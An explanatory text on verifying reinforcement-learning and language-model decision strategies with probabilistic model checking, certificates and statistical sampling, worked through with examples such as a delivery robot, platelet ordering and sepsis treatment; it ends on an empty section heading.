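Each of the robot's strategies so far could be written in a line or two. A strategy learned by reinforcement learning is usually a neural network with thousands of weights, and a reader can learn almost nothing from them about which action it picks in a given state. During training, a program tries actions in a simulated environment, receives numerical rewards for the results, and adjusts the network so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The average reward at the end of training does not show how often the robot crashes, because the rewards for many deliveries can offset one crash.

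A model checker can check a strategy represented by a neural network without analysing the network's weights. It only needs the network's choice in each state the system can reach, and a program can find these choices by running the network on those states.

### Querying the network state by state

COOL-MC, a tool built around Storm, constructs the Markov chain roughly as follows:

1. Put the initial state on a list.
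2. Take a state s off the list. If the chain already contains s, skip it.
3. Add s to the chain with its labels. If the property is already decided there, for instance because the robot has crashed, give s a loop and return to step 2.
4. Run the network on s to get an action a.
5. For every state t with P(s, a, t) > 0, add a transition from s to t with that probability, and put t on the list.
6. Return to step 2 until the list is empty, then pass the chain to Storm.

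Suppose the delivery robot's network picks slow at the junction. The program adds transitions to d, b and c, then runs the network at b. The network returns the action back, which leads to the junction. The junction is already in the chain, so the chain is complete after two queries, and Storm returns 1/26. If the network picks fast instead, the chain contains only j, d and c, and the program never queries the network at b.

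The finished chain contains every state that a run can reach before the property is decided. Suppose it lacked one, and take the first missing state on a run that reaches it. The chain contains the state just before it, so the program queried the network there and added every possible next state, including the supposedly missing one, which is a contradiction. Step 5 treats a one-in-a-million event, which a thousand test runs would almost certainly miss, like any other transition.

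The network can have any number of layers because the program only runs it. However, the method needs a model that lists the next states and their probabilities, whereas training needs only a simulator that produces one outcome at a time. The network's choice of action must also depend only on the current state.

### Networks that output probabilities

Many training methods produce a network that gives each action a probability. To check such a network, Gross and Spieker follow every action with a probability above 0, then weight the transitions with the formula for the induced chain. They compared this with following only the most likely action, and with building the full MDP and computing the maximum over all strategies. Their test environments include Freeway, in which a chicken tries to cross a busy road, and Avoidance, in which an agent dodges two moving obstacles on a grid.

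| Event | Method | States | Transitions | Probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: safe crossing | most likely action | 123 | 340 | 0.7 | 2.5 s |
| | all actions | 496 | 2,000 | 0.7 | 11 s |
| | full model | 496 | 2,800 | 1 | 0.06 s |
| Avoidance: collision in under 100 steps | most likely action | 625 | 8,698 | 0.84 | 1.5 s |
| | all actions | 15,625 | 892,165 | 0.84 | 1,325 s |
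| | full model | 15,625 | 1,529,185 | 1 | 2 s |

The full model gives a probability of 1 for Freeway because some strategy always gets the chicken across, but the trained network succeeds only 70% of the time. Checking only the network's most likely action in each state gives the right answer in both games and takes seconds. But the same shortcut missed the certain collision in Crazy Climber, and a user couldn't tell from the output that the result was wrong.

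When the program followed all actions, the chain had as many states as the full model in all three games. The likely reason is that such networks usually end with a softmax function, which gives every action a probability above 0. Incremental construction then reduces only the number of transitions, here by between 29% and 42%. It was also far slower than building the full model, presumably because the program has to run the network on every state.

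If the full chain is too large to check, an engineer could drop very unlikely actions and send their probability to an extra state that counts as a crash. The result is an upper bound on the crash probability. If the dropped actions have a total probability of at most 0.001 per step, the bound exceeds the true crash probability by less than 0.1 over 100 steps.

### Ordering platelets

Incremental construction saves much more when the network picks a single action. In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) checked a network that orders platelets, the blood cells that stop bleeding. Platelets keep for only about five days, so a blood bank has to throw some away if it orders too many and may not have enough for patients if it orders too few.

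The model is based on a regional blood bank in the north-east of the Netherlands, where hospitals need about 144 batches a week. One unit in the model is four batches, and stock is limited to 30 units. A state records the weekday, the number of units of each age, the pending order, and whether the next event is an order or the day's demand. Demand is random and averages from 1.75 units on Saturdays to 8 on Wednesdays. The full MDP has 1,684,220 states, and the chain for the network's strategy has 5,209 of them, about 0.3%.

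Gross computed two probabilities over 200 steps, which is 100 days because each day takes two steps:

- The stock runs out with probability 0.029. The lowest value that any strategy achieves is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰.
- The stock reaches its maximum, a sign of possible waste, with probability 0.0105. The lowest achievable value is 0.

The network is therefore nearly a hundred million times as likely to run out as the best strategy. Some of this gap may arise because the network was trained to minimise a penalty in which one missing unit counts as much as five expired ones, while the best strategy only has to avoid running out and can let any number expire. It would be fairer to compare the network with the best strategy that wastes no more than the network does. A full stock is also a rough measure of waste, since units can expire in a half-empty store.

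Another query asks how often the stock runs out without first dropping to between 1 and 4 units:

```
P=? [ stock>=5 U<=200 "empty" ]
```

The answer is 0.015, so about half of all stockouts come without this warning. A manager who planned to step in whenever stocks got low would be too late for those, and could not have learned this from the average cost in training.

COOL-MC can also change the network and rebuild the chain to measure the effect. In feature pruning, the program disconnects one input at a time. Disconnecting the number of freshest units raised the stockout probability from 0.029 to about 0.33, while disconnecting the pending order had no effect. These results need careful interpretation because disconnecting an input has the same effect as setting it to zero. The network then behaves as if there were no units of the freshest kind, rather than as if their number were unknown.

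Gross also replaced every order of 14 units with an order of 6. The network places the larger order in 11.8% of the chain's states, but the stockout probability only changed from 0.029 to 0.0287. Gross concludes that the network orders 14 units when there is enough stock to manage with fewer. The system may also rarely visit those states, since the 11.8% figure doesn't account for how often each state is visited.

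The full model was still small enough for Storm to solve, which is how Gross found the best strategies. Counting single batches instead of groups of four would give it several hundred times as many states. The chain for one strategy would grow too, so incremental construction delays state explosion but doesn't prevent it.

### Treating sepsis

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that can lead to organ failure and death. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) uses a public benchmark model that other researchers built from the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients. The model has 717 states, and nearly every one represents a group of patients in a similar condition, described by 47 measurements such as age and blood pressure. Each of the 25 actions combines one of five doses of intravenous fluid with one of five doses of vasopressors,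 drugs that raise blood pressure.

Across all strategies, the probability of survival ranges from 0.633 to 0.8751, and the trained network achieves the maximum. The network first learned to copy an optimal strategy that Storm had computed. During further training, a "shield" replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one. The result therefore shows that a network can reproduce a known optimal strategy, but not that reinforcement learning would have found it alone. Incremental construction reduced the number of transitions from 112,821 to 35,045 but did not reduce the number of states.

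The range over all strategies helps in judging the network's other results. For example, no treatment strategy in the model can bring the probability of severe organ dysfunction below 0.4428, so a result slightly above that would not be evidence of a poor strategy. Gross also labelled each state with the network's chosen treatment to describe what happens to patients. About 22% survive without ever receiving fluids or vasopressors, 54% receive the maximum dose of fluid without vasopressors at some point, and 10% receive the maximum dose of both.

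One test shuffled each measurement's values among the states to see whether the network's choice of treatment changed. In 93.4% of states, the most influential measurement was the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. Gross suspects that the network mostly continues or adjusts the last dose and makes little use of the patient's condition.

This matters for patients who differ from the model, but it does not affect the figure of 0.8751, which is correct for the model whatever the network's choices depend on. The network receives only a few hundred fixed descriptions, and the previous dose may be a convenient way to tell them apart. A real patient can have the same previous dose as one group and the blood pressure of another. The records also date from 2001 to 2012, and the benchmark's designers warn against using it to guide medical practice.

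### Upper bounds for continuous states

The sepsis model is finite only because its designers sorted patients into groups. Many control problems involve quantities such as speed and angle, which can take infinitely many values. If the system starts from one exact state and each step has finitely many outcomes, a limited number of steps still gives a finite chain. But a pendulum may start at any angle within some range, and each angle gives a different chain.

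Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, group the states into boxes, such as all angles between 1 and 2 degrees combined with all speeds in some interval. For each box, their program computes bounds on the output of the neural network that chooses the actions. If the bounds don't show that the network picks the same action everywhere in the box, the program cuts the box in half and tries again. Once they do, it computes a box that is certain to contain every possible next state.

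The result is an MDP whose states are boxes. The strategy is fixed, but the model has choices again because a box doesn't specify exactly where the system is. The maximum probability of failure over these choices is an upper bound on the true probability.

The bound can be far above the true worst case. Suppose the delivery robot also senses the light level, which stays the same throughout a delivery. In dim light its network picks slow, and back at an obstacle. In bright light it picks fast, and would pick push at an obstacle. The robot crashes with probability 1/26 in dim light and 0.1 in bright light, where it never meets an obstacle. If each box covers all light levels, the bound is 0.164, because the worst case combines the slow route from dim light with the push from bright light, which can't happen in a single delivery. Splitting the boxes into dim and bright ones lowers the bound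 to 0.1, which is the exact worst case.

Bacci and Parker tested networks with three layers of 64 neurons that balance a pendulum or a pole on a cart. Each action had a 20% chance of being carried out twice by mistake. Their analysis could cover seven time steps. This took up to about 225,000 boxes and 50 minutes for the pendulum, and about 75,000 boxes and 30 minutes for the pole.

*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) extends the method to networks that output probabilities. Within one region, the probability of braking might vary between 0.2 and 0.5, so the model is an interval MDP, in which each transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single one. The program splits a region until these ranges are narrow enough. The regions can be rectangles, octagons or more general shapes. The networks had two layers of 32 or 64 neurons,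 and the checks covered 6 to 20 steps.

For a car following another car over seven steps, the upper bound on the probability of a collision ranged from 0.031 to 0.62, depending only on how the program grouped the states. The loosest bound took 29 minutes to compute and the tightest took 152. All of these bounds are correct, so the true probability is at most 0.031. For a network that keeps a ball bouncing, grouping the states into rectangles gave an upper bound of 0.63 on the probability that the ball stops within 20 steps. Grouping them into octagons took almost the same time and showed that the ball never stops within those steps. A high upper bound from this method is therefore not evidence that a network is dangerous, and the method can't prove a network unsafe because it gives no lower bound.

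### Supermartingale certificates

A different approach avoids building a model of regions. It extends the certificates from the previous section, which confirm a bound with one test per state, to continuous states. The test uses a function V that gives each state a number of at least 0. For a robot that should deliver without crashing with probability at least 0.96, V must meet three conditions:

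- V is at most 1 in the initial state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − 0.96) = 25 in every crashed state.
- In every other state except the delivered one, the expected value of V after the next step is lower than its current value by at least some fixed amount. States where V is already 25 or more are exempt.

A function like this is a reach-avoid supermartingale. Since V starts at 1 or less and falls on average, the probability that it ever reaches 25 is at most 1/25. If the probability were higher, those runs alone would push the average above 1. V also can't keep falling forever without becoming negative, so every run eventually ends in a delivery or at a value of 25 or more.

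For the robot that always goes slow and back, all three conditions hold if V is 1 at the junction, 1.01 at the blocked path, 25 after a crash and 0 after a delivery. From the junction, the expected next value is 0.02 × 25 + 0.48 × 1.01 ≈ 0.985, which is below 1. Going back from the blocked path lowers V from 1.01 to 1. If the robot waited at the junction instead, V would stay at 1, so the test would correctly fail.

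With continuous states, V can be a second neural network, but no program can test it at infinitely many points. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, divide the space into small cells, test one point in each, and compute a limit on how steeply the functions can change. If V falls at the tested point by more than it could vary within the cell, the condition holds throughout the cell. If the test fails, the program either makes the cells smaller or trains V further on the failed points.

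This is hard when the required success probability is high. To prove a probability of 0.999999, V has to rise from 1 at the initial states to a million at the unsafe states, and such a steep function needs tiny cells. Badings and colleagues use the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to about 14. They also compute tighter bounds on the steepness.

The strategy networks and certificates had three layers of 128 neurons. For four problems with two state variables, the program proved a success probability of at least 0.999999 in under three minutes on average. With three variables, it proved 0.999999 on one problem and 0.9999 on another. With four, it proved 0.9999 in only five of ten attempts, taking up to 90 minutes. Because a probability can't exceed 1, the bounds of 0.999999 are within a millionth of the true values, and the bounds of 0.9999 are within a ten-thousandth.

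The training loop also adjusts the strategy network while it searches for a certificate. The guarantee therefore applies only to the adjusted network, which may behave differently from the original.

*Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) extends the approach by letting the certificate change from one time step to the next, and derives lower bounds on a given controller's success probability. In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) extend it to systems that change continuously in time. They build the test into training by computing the worst possible violation in each cell and training V until these violations total zero, at which point the certificate is valid. This works for up to about five state variables.

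For ten variables, Kong and colleagues train on sampled points instead of cells. They can then state with high confidence that the conditions hold everywhere except in a small region. This result is much weaker, because nobody knows where the region is, and the bound on the success probability is certain only if the conditions hold there too.

*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) points out that the value function computed in reinforcement learning is already close to a certificate. It estimates the total future reward from each state, with later rewards counting for less. Suppose each step in the target earns a reward of 1 and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. The value is then 10 in the target, 9 one step away, 8.1 two steps away and 7.29 three steps away. Subtracting each value from 10 gives 0, 1, 1.9 and 2.71, so the result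 falls as the system approaches the target, as a certificate should.

Abate and colleagues prove that, with suitable rewards and some further conditions, this works for any LTL property that the strategy satisfies with probability 1. It would not help with the delivery robot, which always has some chance of crashing. Their experiments used small grid worlds where they could compute the value function by solving equations. A value function learned by a network is approximate, so it would have to pass the certificate test first.

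### Retraining the network

All these guarantees apply to one fixed network. Further training can change the network's action in any state, and one changed action can lead to states that the old chain doesn't contain. A changed action can also make a certificate fail, because it changes the expected next value of V.

After retraining a network that picks one action per state, an engineer can sometimes reuse the old result. If the network picks the same action as before in every state of the old chain, the chain and all its probabilities are unchanged. For the platelet network, this comparison takes at most 5,209 queries. If any action differs, the program must rebuild the chain from that state onwards and compute the probabilities again. A network that keeps learning while in use would need this check after every update.

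## Checking decisions made by language models

A language model can replace the neural network in the construction from the last section, because the program only needs an action for every state it reaches. But a language model reads and writes text, so the program also has to describe each state in words and turn each reply into an action. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb extended COOL-MC to do this in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025).

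### Encoder, model, parser and fallback

The resulting strategy has the form

σ(s) = parse(model(encode(s)))

The encoder writes a prompt that describes the task, the current state and the required form of the answer. The parser then looks for a valid action in the model's text reply. If it finds none, it returns a fallback action that the engineer chose in advance.

A crash probability computed this way is a property of all four parts combined. Suppose the delivery robot's model replies "I would take the slow route", but the parser accepts only the single word SLOW. If the fallback is the fast route, the robot takes it every time and crashes with probability 0.1 instead of 1/26, even though the model chose correctly. A change to the prompt or the parser therefore requires a new check, just as retraining a network does.

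The encoder also limits the information the model can use. In one task, a taxi carries passengers and must not run out of fuel. The state includes the passenger's location and destination, but the prompt gives only the taxi's coordinates and fuel. Two states that differ only in the passenger's location or destination therefore produce the same prompt and the same action, however capable the model is.

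### Five small models on three tasks

Gross and colleagues tested five open models, all small enough to run on one ordinary computer. They fixed the random seeds so that the same prompt always produced the same reply. For each task they computed the probability of one kind of failure, and compared it with a strategy from reinforcement learning:

| Strategy | Taxi: runs out of fuel | Frozen Lake: falls into water | Stock Market: goes bankrupt |
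|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

These were small models even by the standards of 2025, and the figures do not describe current frontier models.

In Frozen Lake, the agent has to cross from one corner of a slippery 4 × 4 grid to the opposite corner without falling into any of its four holes. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.33 and otherwise slips to one side. Solving the equations shows that an agent moving at random falls into a hole with probability 0.986, so four of the models did barely better than moving at random.

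Mistral also had a crash probability of 0 without completing the task. Its chain had only four states, and the shortest route from start to goal covers seven tiles. The only way to avoid the water within four tiles is to answer UP everywhere on the top row, where the edge blocks the move and the agent slides left and right forever.

The fallback may partly explain DeepSeek's zero in the taxi task, because the parser found no valid action in two of the six states in its chain. The three models that scored 1 ran out of fuel even though the prompt gave the coordinates of the gas station.

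Querying the models took most of the computing time. DeepSeek-R1 generates reasoning text before its answer, and building its 17-state chain for Frozen Lake took over four hours. The other four models took less than 15 seconds each.

### Newer models

*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models on 500 random Frozen Lake maps, some of them 8 × 8. The models had to answer without reasoning first. Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for given options instead of text, reached the goal in 13.4% of runs. Qwen3.8-27B reached it in 9.4% and Gemma-4-E4B in 4.2%, compared with 6.6% for random moves and 74.8% for the best strategy. These percentages are frequencies from simulated runs, not model-checking results.

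All but two of Jev's 4,354 moves were right or down, towards the goal, even though moving left or up was optimal in about half of the cases. Stating the correct strategy in the prompt did not fix this. Listing the tiles where each move could land mostly fixed it, so a different encoder can turn the same model into a much better strategy.

Larger models did far better when they could work on the whole problem at once. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro the PRISM files for Frozen Lake, a taxi task and the stock market, and had them write the weights of a small neural network as plain numbers. Storm then checked each network's probability of completing its task. All 18 networks achieved the highest possible probability before the models received any feedback from Storm. For Frozen Lake, that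 probability is 0.822, which leaves a 0.178 probability of failure, so the 2025 baseline's 0.18 was already close to the best result for an agent that finishes.

In this experiment, the language model writes the strategy once, and the program checks a small network that is quick to query and always gives the same answer to the same input. Neither work model-checks a frontier model that picks every action itself.

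One of Gross's runs also shows that the share of optimal choices can be a poor measure of whether a network meets its requirement. The taxi had to complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel. The first network met this requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states. The language model then edited the weights to correct the choices that weren't optimal. The new network chose optimally in 98.4% of the states but met the requirement with probability 0. The first network's many mistakes did not affect whether it met the requirement. The second network may have made one of its few mistakes on the taxi's actual route, or the taxi may have driven in circles. An action counts as optimal if the taxi can still do as well as possible after it, so a taxi can choose only optimal actions and never finish. After one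 round of feedback from the model checker, the probability was 1 again.

### Sampled answers

Deployed language models usually sample their replies, which makes the strategy randomised. A language model generates text in tokens (words or parts of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The probability σ(s, a) of choosing action a in state s is the total probability of the replies that the parser turns into a. If a is the fallback action, this total also includes the probability of invalid replies. The formula for randomised strategies then gives the Markov chain.

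The sum is easy to compute if each action has a single-token code. Deußer and colleagues read the codes' probabilities after one query, discarded all other tokens and rescaled the codes' probabilities to add up to 1. For 99% of the questions in their main benchmark, the valid codes had a total probability of at least 0.93 before rescaling, so little probability was discarded.

Even a small discarded share can matter. Suppose that at the junction the robot's model answers SLOW with probability 0.88, FAST with 0.07 and something invalid with 0.05, and that the robot always goes back from an obstacle. The crash probability depends on how the robot's software uses these answers:

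| Use of the answers | Probability of fast | Crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| always take the most likely answer | 0 | 0.0385 |
| sample, with slow as the fallback | 0.07 | 0.0462 |
| discard invalid answers and rescale | 0.074 | 0.0466 |
| sample, with fast as the fallback | 0.12 | 0.0512 |

Only the last robot breaks its operator's limit of 0.05. An engineer who checked the rescaled probabilities would have approved it.

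Gross and colleagues (2025) fixed the seed, so the model repeats the same sampled reply each time it gets the same prompt. This is like the earlier robot that tosses one coin at the start. A deployed model that samples a new reply each time is like the robot with many coins, so averaging the results over many seeds does not give the deployed model's crash probability.

Setting the language model to always pick the most likely token should remove the randomness, but Gross notes that cloud services do not guarantee identical replies even then. A Markov chain built from such a service is based on one set of replies, and the deployed model may give different ones.

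### Conversation history as memory

So far each prompt has described only the current state. Many agents also put all previous observations and actions in the prompt. The strategy's memory then includes this history, so the chain needs a separate state for every history that can occur. In Frozen Lake a move has up to three outcomes, so ten moves can produce up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 histories, and a hundred moves up to about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Each history gives a different prompt, which needs its own query.

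Shortening the record in the prompt to the current and previous tiles leaves at most 16 × 16 = 256 combinations. A program outside the model can also keep a few facts, such as whether the robot has met an obstacle, and write them into each prompt. The strategy then has a finite memory small enough for a model checker to handle.

Language models sometimes make poor use of the history they receive. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, Deußer and colleagues found that 44.7% of Jev's steps repeated one of the previous two steps with the same result, although the prompt listed all the earlier steps. The chain for such a model can leave out the history only if the history never changes the action. Even if the history usually has no effect, it may still change the action in a situation that matters.

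The environment is also an obstacle to checking agents that send emails or edit files, because nobody has a table of its states and probabilities. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of language-model agents. They found no system that gives formally grounded guarantees for an agent's whole task.

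### Text generation as a Markov chain

A model checker can also examine the text itself, without any environment. Each state is the text so far, and each transition adds one token. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) shows that a language model with a vocabulary of T tokens and a context window of K tokens is equivalent to a finite Markov chain with roughly Tᴷ states. With a vocabulary of two tokens and a window of three, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. GPT-3 has about 10⁹⁶³² possible transitions. Most possible texts are nonsense, and *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates the number of plausible ones at about T · bᴷ⁻¹, where b is the much smaller number of tokens that can sensibly come next. This number still grows exponentially with K.

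Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, therefore build only part of the chain. Their tool, LLMCHECKER, works as follows:

1. Ask the model for the probabilities of the next token after a given text.
2. Keep the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold α, or until there are k of them.
3. Send the remaining probability to an end state that stands for all other continuations.
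4. Repeat this for every extended text, up to a length of L tokens.

A scoring function then scores each text, for example on gendered words or similarity to a protected passage, and Storm checks PCTL properties of these scores. The probability that Google's Gemma continued the opening words of the novel *Lolita* with nearly the original text was 0.33 for the 7-billion-parameter version and 0.06 for the 2-billion-parameter version.

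Such a result is only a lower bound, because the end state may include other texts that satisfy the property. For the opening "The player won because", LLMCHECKER computed a probability of 0.0365 that Mistral-7B's next five tokens lean towards male terms and 0.0030 that they lean towards female terms. The threshold α was 0.8, so the chain may cover as little as 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the total probability, or less where the limit of k = 15 tokens applies. The unexplored texts could in principle reverse the comparison. The chain already had over 255,000 states, and each of the two queries took about 13 hours.

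The tool BEAVER (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability that a language model gives an acceptable reply. At each step, it extends the most likely unfinished text. The lower bound is the total probability of the finished replies that pass a test, and the upper bound adds the probability of everything still unresolved. In one experiment, five models continued provocative texts under system prompts designed to elicit harmful replies. For Llama-3.3-70B, the bounds on the probability of a non-toxic continuation were 0.022 and 0.237 on average. Checking sampled replies one at a time took over four times as many queries and gave a wider range, from 0.011 to 0.972.

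The replies in these experiments had at most 32 tokens. BEAVER also needs the model's token probabilities, which companies often do not offer for commercial models. For models that reason before they answer, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the reasoning and computed bounds only for the answer that followed. In a programming task, two such models often drafted secure code in their reasoning. In 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for the other, the final answer still had a probability above 0.1 of being insecure, which someone reading only the reasoning would have missed.

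If the replies name actions, bounds like these give each action a range of probabilities. The delivery robot's chain then becomes an interval MDP, and a model checker can compute the lowest and highest crash probabilities within those ranges.

### Testing explanations

People also use language models to explain the decisions of other systems. Suppose one generates the explanation that the delivery robot took the slow route because the fast one is more dangerous. A model checker can test whether the fast route is more dangerous. It is, because the lowest crash probability is 0.1 after choosing fast and 1/26 after choosing slow. A claim that the slow route never leads to a crash would be false.

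Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, turn this idea into an automatic test. They ask a language model about individual states of an MDP: which action is best or worst, how likely success is, which of two states is safer, or whether every successful run has to pass through a given state. They then check the answers against Storm's results. They favour hard questions, such as those where two states have almost the same value.

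Averaged over seven tasks, Qwen3.5 scored 0.85, Gemma 4 31B 0.70 and the very small Gemma 3 1B 0.43, while random answers scored 0.51. With randomly selected questions, Gemma 3 1B's score rose to 0.55, about the same as guessing. Qwen3.5's scores varied widely between tasks. It scored 0.99 on the wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle, which may well have been in its training data, but only 0.59 on scheduling jobs of random length, where guessing scored 0.53.

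A language model that fails these questions cannot reliably explain decisions in that environment. Passing them is weaker evidence, because the questions are about the environment and its best strategies, not the system whose decision needs explaining. Suppose the robot's network picks slow at every junction, even where the fast route is safer. The explanation "it chose the safer route" is then true of this corridor but gives the wrong reason for the choice. Gross and Spieker also warn that a language model that names the best action in single states may still fail to reach the goal when it has to choose every action itself.

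## Estimating the probability from observed runs

The exact methods need a table of states and probabilities. Sometimes nobody can build one because it would have too many rows or the probabilities are unknown. It may still be possible to run the system many times and count the crashes. Statistical model checking does this and bounds the error from seeing only some of the possible runs.

### How many runs are enough

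Suppose a simulator produces k independent runs of the delivery robot under a fixed strategy, and S of them end in a crash. The share p̂ = S/k estimates the true crash probability p. To bound the chance that p̂ is too high by ε or more, take any t > 0. The estimate is too high by ε exactly when e^(t(S − kp)) is at least e^(tkε). A non-negative quantity reaches a level L with probability at most its average divided by L, and each run multiplies the average of e^(t(S − kp)) by at most e^(t²/8). The chance is therefore at most e^(kt²/8 − tkε). This is smallest at t = 4ε, which gives

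P(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2kε²)

The same bound holds for an estimate that is too low, so the total chance of an error of ε or more is at most 2e^(−2kε²). Keeping this below δ requires

k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.01 with 95% confidence, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, so k ≥ ln(40)/0.0002, or 18,445 runs. The robot that always goes slow and back would crash in about 709 of them. This gives an estimate of 0.0384 and an interval from 0.0284 to 0.0484, whose upper end is just below the operator's limit of 0.05. The 95% confidence describes the procedure. If many engineers repeated it, at most 5% would get an interval that misses the true probability.

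The number of states does not appear in the formula, so a model with a billion states needs no more runs than one with four. But sampling does not always take less computation than the exact method. For the platelet network, the exact method needed 5,209 queries, while sampling 18,445 runs of 200 steps requires simulating 3.7 million steps. An error of 0.01 would still be large relative to a stockout probability of 0.029.

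Sampling works with neural networks in the same way as exact checking, since the simulator only needs the network's action at each step. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes this method, called "deep statistical model checking", and its test on Racetrack, a simplified driving task in which a car must reach a goal without hitting a wall. The network can be a black box, but the existing tool needs an executable formal model of the environment. Whole runs also reveal errors that are hard to see from the share of correct choices. In an example from *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023), a Frozen Lake strategy matches an expert in every state but one, where it steps towards a hole.

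Each run can take a long time when it involves a language model. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) reports a simulation of many simple agents, one of which consulted a language model at every step. Twenty runs took 8,917 seconds, compared with about 2 seconds without the language model. Twenty runs were enough in that case because the measured quantity, the share of "happy" agents, barely varied between runs. At the same speed, 18,445 runs would take 95 days on one machine.

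The runs must also be independent, so a language model has to sample its replies afresh in each run instead of reusing one random seed.

### Intervals that are too narrow

The formula is safe but requires more runs than necessary, because it assumes the worst case for every p. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses the exact distribution of the number of crashes. For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, it needs at most 9,701 runs. The interval is also narrower when crashes are rare. For 709 crashes in 18,445 runs, it extends from about 0.036 to 0.041.

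Many tools use textbook intervals that assume the estimate follows a bell curve. These can be badly wrong for small probabilities. For example, the robot that always goes slow and back has no crashes in 50 runs with probability (25/26)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.14. The textbook interval is then exactly 0 to 0, which excludes the true crash probability of 1/26. The interval is therefore wrong at least 14% of the time, although its nominal error rate may be 5%.

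Another mistake is to compute an interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough. Intervals are narrowest when the estimate is close to 0 or 1, so a lucky streak of runs without crashes makes the program more likely to stop. Even the Clopper-Pearson interval loses its guarantee under this stopping rule. The remedy is to fix the number of runs in advance, or to use part of δ for a rough first estimate and calculate the number of remaining runs from it.

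Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of statistical model checkers. Five of eight tools used a sound method for probabilities when the user fixes the number of runs, but only two of ten did when the user fixes the error. The version of PRISM they examined used an unsound method in both cases. They have since built sound defaults into the statistical model checker `modes`.

Average costs are harder to estimate than probabilities. If one run in 1,000 has a very large cost, a sample of 500 runs will contain no such run about 61% of the time. In an example of this kind, Budde and colleagues found that a nominal 95% interval contained the true average only about 39% of the time. A sound interval requires a known maximum cost per run. Without that maximum, sampling can give a guaranteed lower bound on the average cost, but not the useful upper bound that an operator worried about expense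 would want.

### One failure in a million

Suppose the operator wants evidence that the robot crashes in fewer than one run in a million. The general formula with an error of 10⁻⁶ asks for 1.8 trillion runs. A record without any crashes needs far fewer. If the crash probability were 10⁻⁶ or more, n runs would all be free of crashes with probability at most (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ. This falls to 0.05 at

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 10⁻⁶) ≈ 2,995,731

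About 3 million runs without a failure therefore support the claim at 95% confidence. A two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval needs about 3.7 million because it reserves half of δ for errors in the other direction.

A single crash in the 3 million runs raises the upper limit to about 1.6 in a million, so the runs no longer support the claim. A robot that meets the requirement can easily fail this test. If it crashes on average once in two million runs, it has only about a 22% chance of completing 3 million without a crash. Passing the test can therefore support a claim of safety, but failing it is only weak evidence that the robot is unsafe.

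At the speed of the language-model simulation, 3 million runs would take 42 years on one machine. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) names two techniques for rare events.

**Importance sampling** simulates a changed model in which crashes are common, then corrects for the change. Suppose a trip has a crash probability of 10⁻⁶, and the simulator raises this to 0.5. Each crash then counts as 10⁻⁶/0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 1, so the average is still 10⁻⁶. Because every score lies between 0 and 2 × 10⁻⁶ instead of between 0 and 1, the error bound is multiplied by 2 × 10⁻⁶. With 10,000 runs it is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁸, or 3% of the true probability. In longer runs, the weight is a product over all steps of the original probability divided by the changed one, so the engineer has to know both probabilities. A bad change can make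 the estimate worse. If the robot can crash in two ways and the new model makes only one of them common, most samples will miss the other.

**Importance splitting** keeps the original probabilities and starts new runs from states that earlier runs reached on the way to the rare event. Suppose a crash requires three events in sequence, each with probability 0.01 once the previous one has happened. Of 10,000 runs, about 100 reach the first event. The simulator saves their states and starts 10,000 new runs from them. About 100 of these reach the second event, and the simulator repeats the process for the third. Multiplying the three fractions gives an estimate of the crash probability near 10⁻⁶ from 30,000 partial runs. The method requires a simulator that can save and restore its state, and it does not help if the crash happens in a single step.

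Both techniques work best when the engineer already knows roughly how the failure comes about. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* compared rare-event tools on ten problems. One of them, Ragtimer, computes lower bounds for chemical reactions from part of the state space. A lower bound on a failure probability cannot show that a system is safe, because the true probability may be higher.

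### Runs without a natural end

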